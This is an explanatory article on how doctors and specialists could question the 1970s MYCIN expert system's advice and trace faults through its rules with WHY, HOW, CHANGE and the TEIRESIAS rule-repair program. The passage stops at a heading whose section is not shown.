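# How domain experts can question and dispute an expert system's advice

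## How a rule-based consultation works and what an expert can dispute in it

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying stored knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. Programmers get the rules from human specialists, often by talking through difficult cases with them and recording their judgements. The advice then goes to a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the subject, such as a doctor or repair technician. The expert must decide whether to act on it and is usually responsible for the outcome. Since the 1970s, the builders of these systems have worked on how domain experts can question the advice and, when it looks wrong, find the faulty step.

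A group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University started MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise on the treatment of bacterial infections. They made openness to questions a design goal, and they later published a very detailed account of the work that even includes their e-mail arguments. As evidence that such advice was needed, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites an audit of a community hospital in which 340 patients had received antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of doctors and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. MYCIN was meant to stand in when no infection specialist was available, so its typical user would know medicine well but antibiotics less well.

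A doctor treating an infection must first judge whether the bacteria in a sample are causing disease, since healthy people also carry plenty of bacteria. The doctor must then identify the organism, determine which drugs could work against it, and choose among them for the patient. Full laboratory identification usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor bases the first prescription on partial evidence. MYCIN gave advice on this first prescription.

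### Rules, and the questions they produce

MYCIN's knowledge base, its store of rules and facts, held 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of the shortest, Rule 009, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under Rule 009, if the Gram stain of an organism is negative and the organism is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis. The .8 is a certainty factor, the specialist's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

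A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. This separation makes the rules easier to dispute. They are all built from the same small set of components, so the program can translate any of them into rather stiff English, and a specialist who can't program can read Rule 009 and disagree with it.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a consultation, which is one session with the program. The inference engine starts from a goal and works backwards to the facts it needs, a method called backward chaining. Rule 092 contains the goal, which is roughly to list the possible drugs and pick the best one if any organism requires treatment. To determine whether any organism does, the program looks up the relevant rules and finds Rule 090, under which organisms that cause significant disease require treatment. Five more rules deal with whether the disease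 is significant. Under one of them, Rule 038, an organism is probably significant if the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor.

The program prompts the doctor for laboratory findings straight away and turns to its rules only if the doctor does not have the answer. Since most conclusions are uncertain, it tries every rule relevant to a question, even after one succeeds. It keeps a rule trace, a record of which rules it tried, which succeeded, and why the others failed.

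The program opens with some standard questions, which the builders added because doctors were annoyed when the basics came late. After that, it asks only about facts that some rule uses, so a fact that no rule mentions cannot enter the consultation, however relevant it may be. The order of a rule's conditions also affects which questions the doctor sees. The program checks the conditions one after another and drops the rule at the first false one, so it may never ask the questions that belong to the later conditions.

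### The arithmetic of certainty

Certainty factors range from -1, where the evidence rules a conclusion out, to 1, where the evidence proves it. Zero means there is no evidence, or equal evidence for and against. Doctors can also attach a certainty factor to their own answers, and the system treats an answer without one as fully certain.

Shortliffe works through a rule with three conditions: an organism that is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen) belongs to the family of *E. coli* and its relatives, with a factor of .8. Say the three conditions hold with certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. The program takes the lowest of these as its certainty that all three hold together, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

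.6 × .8 = .48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two figures X and Y as X + Y(1 − X). With .5 from the second rule, the new evidence closes half of the distance that remains to 1:

.48 + .5 × (1 − .48) = .74

A condition of this kind counts as met only if its certainty exceeds .2, a threshold the builders chose by trial. If the doctor's confidence that the organism is aerobic falls from .6 to .3, the first rule still yields a certainty of .24, but at a confidence of .2 the rule yields nothing.

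Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. The first version of the program subtracted the total opposition from the total support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by the program's builders, reports that eight or nine favourable rules could bring the support to .999, and a single contrary rule of .8 would then reduce the result to .199, just under the threshold for considering the conclusion. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two figures. In this example that gives .199 ÷ .2, or .995, so the same evidence made the conclusion almost certain.

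Certainty factors are not probabilities, although they look like them. A later analysis, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that their original definition is inconsistent with the formulas that combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe favour a successor based on probability theory.

In 1979, two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered to MYCIN's advice. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. When a positive factor could take only the values 0, .333, .666 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With only 0, .5 and 1 available, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. The builders say the treatment changed less often because one drug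 covers many organisms. That may not carry over to other subjects, and ten cases are very few. Still, a doctor who thinks that a .8 should have been a .6 probably has a weak objection to MYCIN's prescription, and would have a better one if the rule did not fit the patient.

### What there is to dispute

In this invented case, a man of 60 is in a hospital far from Stanford. He has a high fever and is getting worse, and his blood sample has grown a Gram-negative rod that the laboratory has not yet identified. Two weeks ago he scalded his arm. The burn has nearly healed, but he has a few dark sores on his legs. His doctor consults MYCIN and answers no to its question about whether the man is a burn patient. After about fifty questions, the program lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Enterobacter* as the organisms to treat and recommends the antibiotic gentamicin. The rules that follow are MYCIN's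 own, and the recommendation copies a sample consultation reproduced in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

Some of the doctor's doubts will concern the assumptions, which include the facts entered and the kind of patient and hospital that the rules presuppose. The doctor may question the "no" entered about the burn, because a half-healed scald is a borderline case and the doctor could have entered "yes" with a low certainty. The specialist who wrote the rule may also have meant something narrower or wider by "burn patient" than the doctor did. The system's builders acknowledged this risk for the word "adequate" in a question about dosage, and said that they could not guarantee to remove such ambiguities.

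MYCIN also relies on assumptions that never appear as questions. If the laboratory has not yet tested the patient's own bacteria, MYCIN chooses drugs using a table of Stanford Hospital figures for how often each organism responds to each drug. The figure for gentamicin against *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous organism relevant to this case, is .96, although resistant strains were already becoming more common. Shortliffe remarks that another hospital could easily enter its own data, but a doctor using the system would have to know whether anyone had done so.

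An expert can accept every fact and still object to the values, meaning which harms count and how heavily. *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so MYCIN's rules give it extra weight in burned patients. The certainty factor in such a rule combines the chance that the organism is present with the harm of missing it, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone. The choice of drug involves a different trade-off. One rule reserves gentamicin for *Pseudomonas* and two other organisms, unless the patient is too ill to risk a related drug while the laboratory finishes its tests. The doctor at the bedside and the person in charge of infection control may disagree about which patients are too ill, without either being wrong about the medicine.

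Members of the project expected their numbers to provoke this sort of argument. In a 1976 e-mail, Jan Aikins passed on a warning from a Stanford professor of infectious diseases that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's certainty factors (CFs). "By defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement," Aikins wrote, and counted this as a reason against defining them too closely. But a doctor who wants to contest the advice has reason to want them closely defined.

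The worst fault in the imagined case lies in the procedure, meaning the rules that the program tried and the questions that it never asked. MYCIN never asked about the sores, although it has a rule for them. Rule 040 adds strong support for *Pseudomonas* if the organism came from the blood and the patient has a particular kind of skin lesion. But the specialist behind this rule would ask about lesions only when already suspecting *Pseudomonas*, and the program follows the same order, partly to avoid bothering doctors with minor details. Suppose that the suspicion never arises because "no" was entered for the burn. The most telling sign in the case is then never recorded, although every line on the screen is true. To find the fault, the doctor has to look for a rule that should have applied and did not, which is much harder than checking the rules that did.

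The ranking of drugs was even harder to inspect. In the early version, ordinary program code outside the rules did the ranking. MYCIN's explanations consisted of printed rules, so it could not explain well why it ranked one drug above another until Clancey rewrote the ranking code.

Lastly, an expert can dispute the result. An experienced doctor may feel that the case looks like *Pseudomonas* before being able to name anything wrong in the reasoning, and that is a fair reason to go back over the steps. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch when the recommendation looks sensible. Here the diagnosis missed *Pseudomonas*, but gentamicin also acts against it, so a doctor who checks only whether the prescription seems reasonable will miss the error. The prescription is also incomplete, because MYCIN has a rule that adds a second drug, carbenicillin, once *Pseudomonas* is known.

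A doctor who doubted a fact could test whether it affected MYCIN's advice by typing CHANGE and the number of a question. The program then erased its conclusions, kept all the other answers and reasoned through the case again. If the advice changed, it had depended on that fact. In the imagined case, a new answer about the burn could lead MYCIN to consider *Pseudomonas* and then to ask the question about the sores. The commands WHY and HOW displayed the rules behind a question or a conclusion, but altering a rule was a job for the specialists who maintained the knowledge base.

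### Bias in the advice and in the person who receives it

An assumption, value judgement, procedure or result can be wrong for a single patient. Bias is an error in any of these that goes in the same direction in case after case. If a hospital with more resistant bacteria used Stanford's figures on drug response, the figures would repeatedly overrate the same drugs, but no single consultation would look odd. The rules may also be biased. Relatively few of them have negative certainty factors, and the builders suspected that specialists find it more natural to state evidence for a conclusion than evidence against it. A doctor who examines one case at a time would find either bias hard to notice.

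Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. Displaying every rule a program used achieves nothing if the doctor reads only the name of the drug before prescribing it.

### Why the builders wanted objections

MYCIN's designers wanted it to explain its reasoning partly so that doctors would use it. They had noticed that doctors tended to reject programs that present conclusions as dogma. One of the requirements they drew up in 1974, which *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reprints in summary, was that the program should reveal enough of its reasoning for the doctor to decide whether to follow its recommendation. Doctors are also morally and legally responsible for what happens to the patient, as the builders point out in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, so they need to understand the grounds for the advice.

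According to the same chapter, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology greatly influenced the project. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, Gorry (1973) looked back on a program that advised on acute kidney failure by decision analysis, a formal method for choosing among a small set of actions. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought that the method could not be the sole basis of a program for so complex a field. For experts to use and improve a program directly, he argued, it would have to give its reasons in terms that a physician understands, and show the expert the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". Experts would thus need to be able to correct the program's reasoning as well as read it. MYCIN's CHANGE command let doctors correct the facts they had entered, but not the rules.

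Gorry had in mind the experts who help to build a program. MYCIN's team extended the idea to the doctors who would receive the advice. By the team's own account, the first explanation command printed the current rule in programming code to help Shortliffe find bugs, and the group concluded only later, at its weekly meetings, that an English version would be useful to doctors. When the team later listed its reasons for wanting explanations, it named understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion fits poorly with Gorry's demand, because a doctor who is persuaded by an explanation stops disputing the advice, whether or not it is right.

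In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) used a questionnaire to ask 146 physicians what a consultation system should be able to do. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors, a response rate of 41%. The physicians rated 15 statements from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives the average rating for some of them.

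| Statement about consultation systems | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Should explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Should be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
| Should simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Should never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| Should never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| Should become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

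Explanation was rated highest of all 15 items, and the order of the ratings stayed the same among those who filled in the form again after the course. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if it is accurate. That conclusion is firmer than the ratings justify. Nobody had to choose between an accurate system that explains nothing and a less accurate one that explains itself. The item on diagnosis contains the word "never", and a doctor who doesn't demand perfection may still expect a very low error rate. Opinions on that item also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.31 against 0.80 for explanation.

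Teach and Shortliffe wavered on how widely their findings apply. In a footnote they decline to generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but a page later they say they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey.

A survey like this shows what doctors said they wanted, but not whether they would read an explanation late at night or catch a mistake in it. In the same questionnaire, doctors on average thought it rather unlikely that consultation systems would lead to reliance on "cookbook medicine" and weaken judgement. Of the physicians who made this forecast, 46% reported no experience with computers.

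## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: tracing a wrong diagnosis back through the rules

MYCIN kept its rule trace as a history tree. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, and the rules and questions the program tried in order to reach it. When one of those rules needed a fact, finding that fact became a goal one level down.

Scott and colleagues print a small branch of such a tree. The goal at the top is to identify the patient's organism. Rule 003 can help with that, but it requires the organism's category, the broad group of bacteria it belongs to. Rule 037 can supply the category, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can determine that, so the branch ends in a question to the doctor.

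Two commands let the doctor move through the tree during the consultation. WHY moved up from the current question towards the goal, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to its evidence.

### Up to the goal and down to the evidence

In an exchange printed by Scott and colleagues, MYCIN asks in question 15 whether the patient's illness is a hospital-acquired infection. The doctor may not see what this has to do with the identity of a bacterium, and types WHY. Because WHY alone could mean several things, MYCIN first restates it as a full question. It then displays Rule 037, starting with the conditions that already hold, which are that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is evidence of .8 that the organism belongs to the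 Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli* and its relatives, and evidence of .1 that it is *Pseudomonas*.

A second WHY moves up one level and displays Rule 003, which shows what the category is used for. The sample came from a normally sterile source, so if the organism also behaves towards oxygen like one or more members of its category, the rule gives evidence of .9 for each of those members.

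The doctor then checks the evidence by typing HOW 1.3, where 1.3 is the number of the line about oxygen. MYCIN answers that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question, 11.

At that point the program has nothing more to show. To check the stain, the doctor has to look at the slide again or call the laboratory. If the stain is wrong, the doctor can correct the answer and rerun the case.

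In reply to WHY, MYCIN listed the organism's oxygen requirement, "facultative", among the facts already established, worded the same way as the Gram stain. The doctor had to ask HOW to learn that the Gram stain was the doctor's own observation, while "facultative" was an inference with a certainty of .8. MYCIN multiplies a rule's certainty by that of its least certain premise, so even if the doctor is sure about the hospital, Rule 037 yields .8 × .8 = .64 for this patient, not the .8 on the screen. A doctor who stopped after the first WHY would be too confident in the conclusion.

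Sometimes it is less obvious that a conclusion draws on the doctor's own input. In another example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks how MYCIN knows that the organism is *E. coli*. The program lists three rules, which bring the certainty up to .74, and then adds that the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3 in answer to question 9. The diagnosis therefore rests partly on the doctor's hunch and is not fully independent support for it.

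A user has to ask WHY many times to trace a long chain of rules. *Explanation* (1980), a draft book chapter on these commands, describes a version of WHY that takes a number and covers several steps in one answer. The program measured the length of each step as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule with a factor of 1 therefore has zero length. The rationale was that such rules are mostly definitions and tell the user little.

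A short answer is convenient for a reader in a hurry, but it can hide something worth disputing. In the chapter's example, WHY 4 compresses three rules into one sentence. One of them, Rule 021, has a factor of 1 and treats the site of a culture as a site of infection if the organism there is causing significant disease and the specimen is less than seven days old. The short answer leaves out the seven-day limit. A doctor with an eight-day-old specimen might want to dispute that limit, but would first have to type EXPLAIN to see the steps in full.

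According to the same chapter, the designers put accuracy above ease of understanding and resisted the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. They also conceded that WHY had only one meaning. Users could not use it to find out why MYCIN had asked one question instead of another, or why a rule was medically true.

### Asking about what did not happen

WHY and HOW explain the steps the program took. A doctor who thinks it missed something also needs to ask about steps it did not take. For this, MYCIN had a question answerer that accepted typed English. Its method was rather crude. It reduced each sentence to key words with a dictionary of about 1,400 terms, matched these against some 50 patterns to identify the type of question, and looked up the answer in the history tree or the rules.

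In an example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program finds every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, in this case only Rule 033, and looks up why it failed. Rule 033 requires the organism to be a coccus, which it is not. The doctor asks why not, and learns that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

In a longer example, the doctor asks whether MYCIN found out about the patient's blood count. The program answers that it had no reason to ask, because only Rule 109 would have used the result. Rule 109 helps to decide whether an organism is a contaminant, meaning that it got into the sample but is not making the patient ill, and the program never had reason to look into that either. The doctor asks why, and learns that six rules would have used a conclusion about contamination, but none of them succeeded.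 The doctor picks one, Rule 159, and finds that it applies only if there is some suspicion of a particular species of *Corynebacterium*. The doctor asks another question and learns that there is none, and that the leading candidates are *E. coli* at .74 and *Bacteroides* at .7.

After three questions, the doctor has a specific objection to make, perhaps that contamination should be considered whatever the suspected organism is. But the doctor has followed only one of six rules, and would have to look up the other five to be sure that contamination should not have come up in any of them.

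The doctor in the imagined case of the scalded man could have used the same method. Asking why MYCIN never found out about skin lesions would have led to Rule 040, then to the missing suspicion of *Pseudomonas*, and then to the "no" about the burn. But the doctor would have had to think of the sores first. HOW would not have helped, because in an ordinary consultation it left out the rules that had failed. *Explanation* remarks that failed rules are not normally useful to the average observer. They were useful to an expert looking for a fault, and the program listed them for that purpose.

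### The case of Albert Hall

Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN project, wrote a companion program named TEIRESIAS, after the blind prophet in *Oedipus the King*. It was meant to let specialists who could not program find and correct mistakes in MYCIN's rules themselves. Davis (1979) prints a complete session in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*.

The patient, Albert Hall, is 34. A Gram-negative rod grew in all three of his blood samples, both with and without oxygen. His doctors think it entered through the gut. He did not catch it in hospital, he has no burns, and his immune system is sound. After 27 answers like these, MYCIN lists two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

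TEIRESIAS then prompts the expert to say whether the list is correct. The expert types in that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus* are missing, which makes three errors. The expert can now look for the cause without help, let TEIRESIAS guide the search, or postpone it, and chooses the guided search.

TEIRESIAS begins with *Pseudomonas* because the project had found that a wrongly included answer often shares its cause with other errors. It prints Rule 184, which produced that answer. Under this rule, if an organism's category is not known and the organism is a Gram-negative, facultative rod, there is weak evidence (.3) for *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS asks whether the rule is correct, and the expert answers yes. It then asks whether the rule should have failed for this patient. The expert again answers yes, and says it should have failed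 at the first condition because MYCIN should have determined the organism's category.

So the search moves back one step, from the identity to the category. TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the correct category, and the expert answers Enterobacteriaceae. Two rules could have concluded this, but both had failed. Rule 116 applies only to babies up to about two months old who have meningitis and whose Gram stain is unknown. Rule 050 is for infections caught in hospital.

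The expert judges both rules correct and agrees that neither applies to Albert Hall. If the existing rules are all correct and behaved as they should, the knowledge base must be missing a rule. TEIRESIAS asks the expert for one that would support concluding Enterobacteriaceae for this patient, and the expert supplies Rule 383. In its final form, the rule has three conditions: the infection is a primary bacteraemia (a blood infection with no known source elsewhere), the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism entered through the gut. If all three hold, there is evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

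TEIRESIAS reruns the consultation with the stored answers, and MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, as the expert wanted. Davis's draft chapter *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) explains how Rule 383 corrected three errors. It supplied the category, so Rule 184 failed and *Pseudomonas* disappeared. Rule 084 had failed the first time because it needed a category. This time it succeeded and added the two missing organisms.

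The guidance was convenient here but not necessary, since *Explanation* prints the same case with the expert searching alone. Three HOW commands are enough to find the two failed rules and the conditions that made them fail. With TEIRESIAS guiding the search, though, the expert has to commit to a judgement at each step and cannot remain generally dissatisfied with the diagnosis.

### The steps for re-checking a result

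Davis worked out the possible causes of a wrong conclusion from the way MYCIN applied its rules. Either a rule that succeeded draws the wrong conclusion, a rule succeeded that should have failed, a rule failed that should have succeeded, or a needed rule is missing. An expert can use this list to trace an error by starting with the conclusion that looks wrong and judging each rule that could have produced it.

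| What the expert finds | What to do next |
|---|---|
| A rule that succeeded is medically wrong | Correct the rule |
| A rule that succeeded is sound, but one of its conditions should not have held | Ask the same questions about that condition |
| A rule failed that should have succeeded | Correct the rule, or ask the same questions about the condition that stopped it |
| Every rule is sound and behaved as it should | Supply the missing rule |

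The search moves back through the chain until it reaches a faulty rule, a gap in the rules, or a fact the doctor entered. It always ends because every branch of the history tree ends in a question to the doctor or a goal for which no rule succeeded.

Missing rules are the hardest to recognise, partly because they can be missing in more than one place. If the expert had said that Rule 184 was sound and was right to succeed for Albert Hall, but *Pseudomonas* was still wrong, TEIRESIAS would have concluded that MYCIN lacked a rule against *Pseudomonas* strong enough to outweigh the .3 in its favour. A single yes or no from the expert can therefore lead to a quite different repair for the same wrong diagnosis, yet TEIRESIAS usually did not let the expert take back an answer. *Knowledge Acquisition I* calls the program "somewhat inflexible and unforgiving".

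The expert may also find that every rule is sound, that each one succeeded or failed as it should have, and that no rule is missing, yet the diagnosis is still wrong. In that case, which Davis treats as a last resort, the fault must lie in the inference engine or in the arithmetic of certainty factors. TEIRESIAS was built on the assumption that this machinery was right and that any error lay in the medical knowledge, so it could only record the problem for the programmers.

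TEIRESIAS also took a correct diagnosis as a sign that nothing had gone wrong in the reasoning. Two mistakes in a consultation can cancel each other out, as *Knowledge Acquisition I* acknowledges, but the search for errors starts only when an expert rejects a result.

Once the search has led to a rule, the expert still has to say what is wrong with it. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, tried to narrow down the possible faults for a program that interprets measurements from boreholes. If a geologist deleted one of its conclusions, the program treated this as a sign that the conditions of the rule behind it might be too broad, among other possible faults. If the geologist added a conclusion, the program treated this as a sign that a rule which could have drawn it might be too narrow.

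It could then check the stored reasons for the suspect rule. One rule recognises a kind of geological fault by a disturbed stretch of less than 50 feet in the borehole. That limit was derived from a maximum thickness of 13 feet for the disturbed rock, a figure based on experience on the Gulf Coast. If the rule misses such a fault, the 13-foot figure is one possible cause. A geologist can answer "Is 13 feet too low for this region?" much more easily than "What is wrong with this rule?" But the team had to write out the reasons for the rule by hand, and MYCIN's rules came without any.

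### "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis"

Getting Rule 383 into the knowledge base took several attempts. The expert typed its conditions as two lines of ordinary English, and TEIRESIAS turned them into four conditions, none of them quite right. One was that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, which the expert had not written and which was false for Albert Hall. TEIRESIAS translated its version back into English for approval, and the expert corrected it clause by clause.

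The misreading came from the way TEIRESIAS interpreted text. It looked up the possible meanings of each word, put together every rule that the words could stand for, and scored the candidates. The score depended partly on the words, but more on how closely the candidate resembled the rules already in the knowledge base. As a result, Davis writes, the program tends to "hear what it expects to hear". A misread rule will therefore look like a normal one, and an expert who skims the translation could easily approve it.

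Once the expert approved the rule's wording, TEIRESIAS displayed a message about its content. The message began "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis, but did you know" and said that most rules about an organism's category that mention the site of the culture and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS offered to add this condition, using the gut as the value from Albert Hall's record, and the expert accepted. It also offered to add a conclusion about the organism's identity, because most such rules have one, but the expert declined.

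The remark about the point of entry almost certainly improved the rule. Without it, Rule 383 would have assigned nearly every primary bacteraemia to the Enterobacteriaceae, since blood is a sterile site. Specialists who write rules are often stating their knowledge for the first time, and they leave out things they would never overlook when treating a patient. A program with access to every existing rule can remind them of what they left out.

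Some evidence also suggests that the patterns behind these remarks meant something to doctors. Davis asked three of the project's clinicians to each sort 300 rules into groups of similar rules. They chose the same groups, apart from some finer subdivisions, and disagreed substantially about only six rules. TEIRESIAS organised its model of the knowledge base in a similar way, by what the rules conclude. But the clinicians may have agreed partly because working with the project had taught them to think in its terms.

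The program found its patterns by counting. For each group of rules, it built a rule model, a summary of a typical rule in the group. It included a fact in the model if the fact appeared in at least 30% of the group's rules. It linked two facts if at least 80% of the rules containing the first also contained the second. It also gave each pattern a strength, the sum of the certainty factors of the rules that displayed it.

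In the remark to Dr. Davis, "most rules" referred to only two rules. The model for category rules was based on six, with factors of .33, .70, .80, .90, 1.0 and 1.0. The pattern about the point of entry had a strength of 1.23, and only .33 and .90 add up to that. One of the two rules is Rule 116, the rule about babies with meningitis, which does not mention a point of entry in the form printed in the same session.

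TEIRESIAS missed a stronger pattern. Five of the six rules mention the organism's Gram stain and shape, with a combined strength of 3.83, but rule 383 mentions neither. As it stands, rule 383 would also apply to an enterococcus, a round, Gram-positive gut bacterium that does not belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, and some other rule would have to prevent the mistake. TEIRESIAS commented only when a rule matched part of a pattern. Rule 383 contained two parts of the pattern about the point of entry, which prompted a comment about the third, but it contained no part of the pattern about stain and shape.

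The rerun could not reveal the problem either, because Albert Hall's organism is a Gram-negative rod and the rule works for him. Before the rerun, TEIRESIAS checked whether any condition of a new rule was sure to fail for the current patient and, if so, offered the expert a chance to change it. That makes sense for repairing one case, but it encourages rules tailored to a single patient. Davis had looked only briefly at how to determine a new rule's effects on the rest of the knowledge base, and he lists this among the unsolved problems.

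The remarks therefore catch omissions, but they also pull new rules towards the old ones. *Knowledge Acquisition I* concedes that the method equates frequent appearance with importance and cannot distinguish an accident from a meaningful connection. If the existing rules share a mistake, an expert who tries to correct it will write an untypical rule, and the program will comment on it for that reason. Davis expected that the program might then "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". The expert always made the final decision, and turned down one suggestion out of two. But accepting a ready-made condition takes less effort than thinking about whether it belongs in the rule, and nobody measured how often experts accepted a bad one.

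At the end, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for the reason behind the new rule, because the project's specialists had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it. The expert typed that the system had failed to realise it could conclude the category, which allowed Rule 184 to go wrong. That explains why MYCIN needed a rule, but a doctor who later doubts Rule 383 would not learn from it why bacteria that enter through the gut should belong to this family.

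### Who could use the method

The session with Albert Hall is a demonstration. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, which he says he chose to display as many of the program's features as possible. The expert in the session, "Dr. Davis", shares a name with the man who wrote the program. In the version printed in *Explanation*, the patient falls ill in December 1977, a year after the date of the consultation. According to *Knowledge Acquisition I*, no experts had yet tested TEIRESIAS. The session therefore shows that the search can work when a single rule is missing and the person searching understands the program thoroughly. Davis thought the approach suited the later stages of building a knowledge base, when errors may come from one or a few missing rules, and would work less well while whole areas of the subject were still missing.

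Rule 037, from the exchange about hospital infections, assigns a Gram-negative, facultative rod to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch it in hospital. Albert Hall's organism fits this description exactly. Oddly, TEIRESIAS listed the rule neither among those that had succeeded nor among those that had failed, although it is one of the six in the rule model. If Rule 037 had been in use in this form, MYCIN would have identified the category and the error would not have occurred.

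Davis does not name the rule he deleted. He writes as if Rule 383 restored it, but deleting Rule 037 would explain the session better. If he did delete Rule 037, the expert replaced it with a different rule that happens to give the right answer for this patient. Rule 037 may also have been worded differently at the time. Rules did change between versions. For example, Rule 184 has a factor of .3 in Davis's session and .1 in an example by Scott and colleagues. Either way, the expert could judge only the rules on the screen. When a sound rule is left out of the list by mistake, the expert will conclude that the knowledge base lacks it and write a second one.

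A doctor on a ward would have been in a much weaker position than Dr. Davis. The search begins with the expert typing the correct diagnosis, but doctors consulted MYCIN because they did not yet know what the organism was. Albert Hall's doctor could still judge better than anyone at Stanford whether he caught his infection in hospital, and a doctor with a good general knowledge of medicine may also notice that a rule makes no sense. But MYCIN was meant to stand in overnight for a specialist, and it takes a specialist to recognize that Rule 184 should have failed because the organism's category could be determined, or to know roughly what a missing rule would contain.

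The doctor could not change a rule either. A specialist could, but the changes did not automatically apply to other users. TEIRESIAS stored them in a file under the specialist's name and offered to restore them at the next session, so each specialist could work with a personal version of MYCIN. The changes entered the common knowledge base only after the project's experts had agreed to them. This protected other users from one person's errors and let specialists who disagreed about a rule keep using their own versions without settling which of them was right.

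The most useful part of TEIRESIAS for an expert who could not write rules may have been the option to defer the problem. If the expert chose it, the program sent the maintainers a note with the case number and the list of wrong or missing organisms. The expert only had to judge the diagnosis, without knowing what had caused the error.

*Knowledge Acquisition I* also proposes finding rules that need to change by comparing MYCIN's original diagnoses with the final laboratory results. Davis had not built this. It would have suited the ward better than the guided search, because any doctor with the results could have said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong. But by then the patient would have been on the first prescription for a day or two.

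## The reasons and value judgements a rule leaves out

MYCIN could apply a rule correctly even if nobody had written down why the rule held. This became a problem when William Clancey tried to teach from the rules. His program GUIDON tutored medical students, and the plan was to reuse the explanations that MYCIN already gave to doctors. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports that these explanations helped students surprisingly little. The rules recorded what the specialists concluded from which facts, but not their reasons or how they worked through a case. A doctor who wants to dispute the advice needs both the reasons and the method.

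### The tetracycline rule

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, he puzzled over a one-line rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, do not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. He understood the wording but not the reason for the rule.

Clancey later wrote out the steps that connect the two halves of the rule:

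tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

The first two arrows are claims about chemistry and physiology, and research could prove them wrong. The third is a judgement that permanently blackened teeth are bad for a person, and the last is a judgement that this harm is bad enough to give up the drug. Clancey remarks that people are usually content once an explanation reaches an undesirable change, and do not ask why anyone would mind having black teeth. They do not need to ask in an ordinary case, but the steps left unexplained are the ones that depend most on the patient's situation.

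Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the only drug at hand that is likely to work. A doctor who knows the reasoning behind the rule can see that its medical steps still hold and the child's teeth may well stain. Only the comparison has changed, because the alternative to stained teeth is now a serious risk of death. Clancey uses much the same case to argue that a doctor who understands the assumptions behind a rule can deliberately break it.

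A doctor who has only the rule cannot make this comparison. The rule forbids the drug without stating the harm, so it would look the same if the drug stopped children's breathing. The age limit is also hard to judge. It was 7 in the version Clancey remembers from 1975 and 8 in the 1983 paper, and nothing in the rule indicates what happens to a child a month under the limit who takes the drug. Many doctors already know how tetracycline affects teeth, but MYCIN's users would meet other prohibitions whose purpose they could not guess.

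Reasons also help in cases that the rules do not cover. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people were normally exposed to only by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. This time, freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A rule that depends on the patient's travels will fail in such cases, but a specialist who knows how people are exposed to the organism can make sense of them.

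### What the conditions of a rule are for

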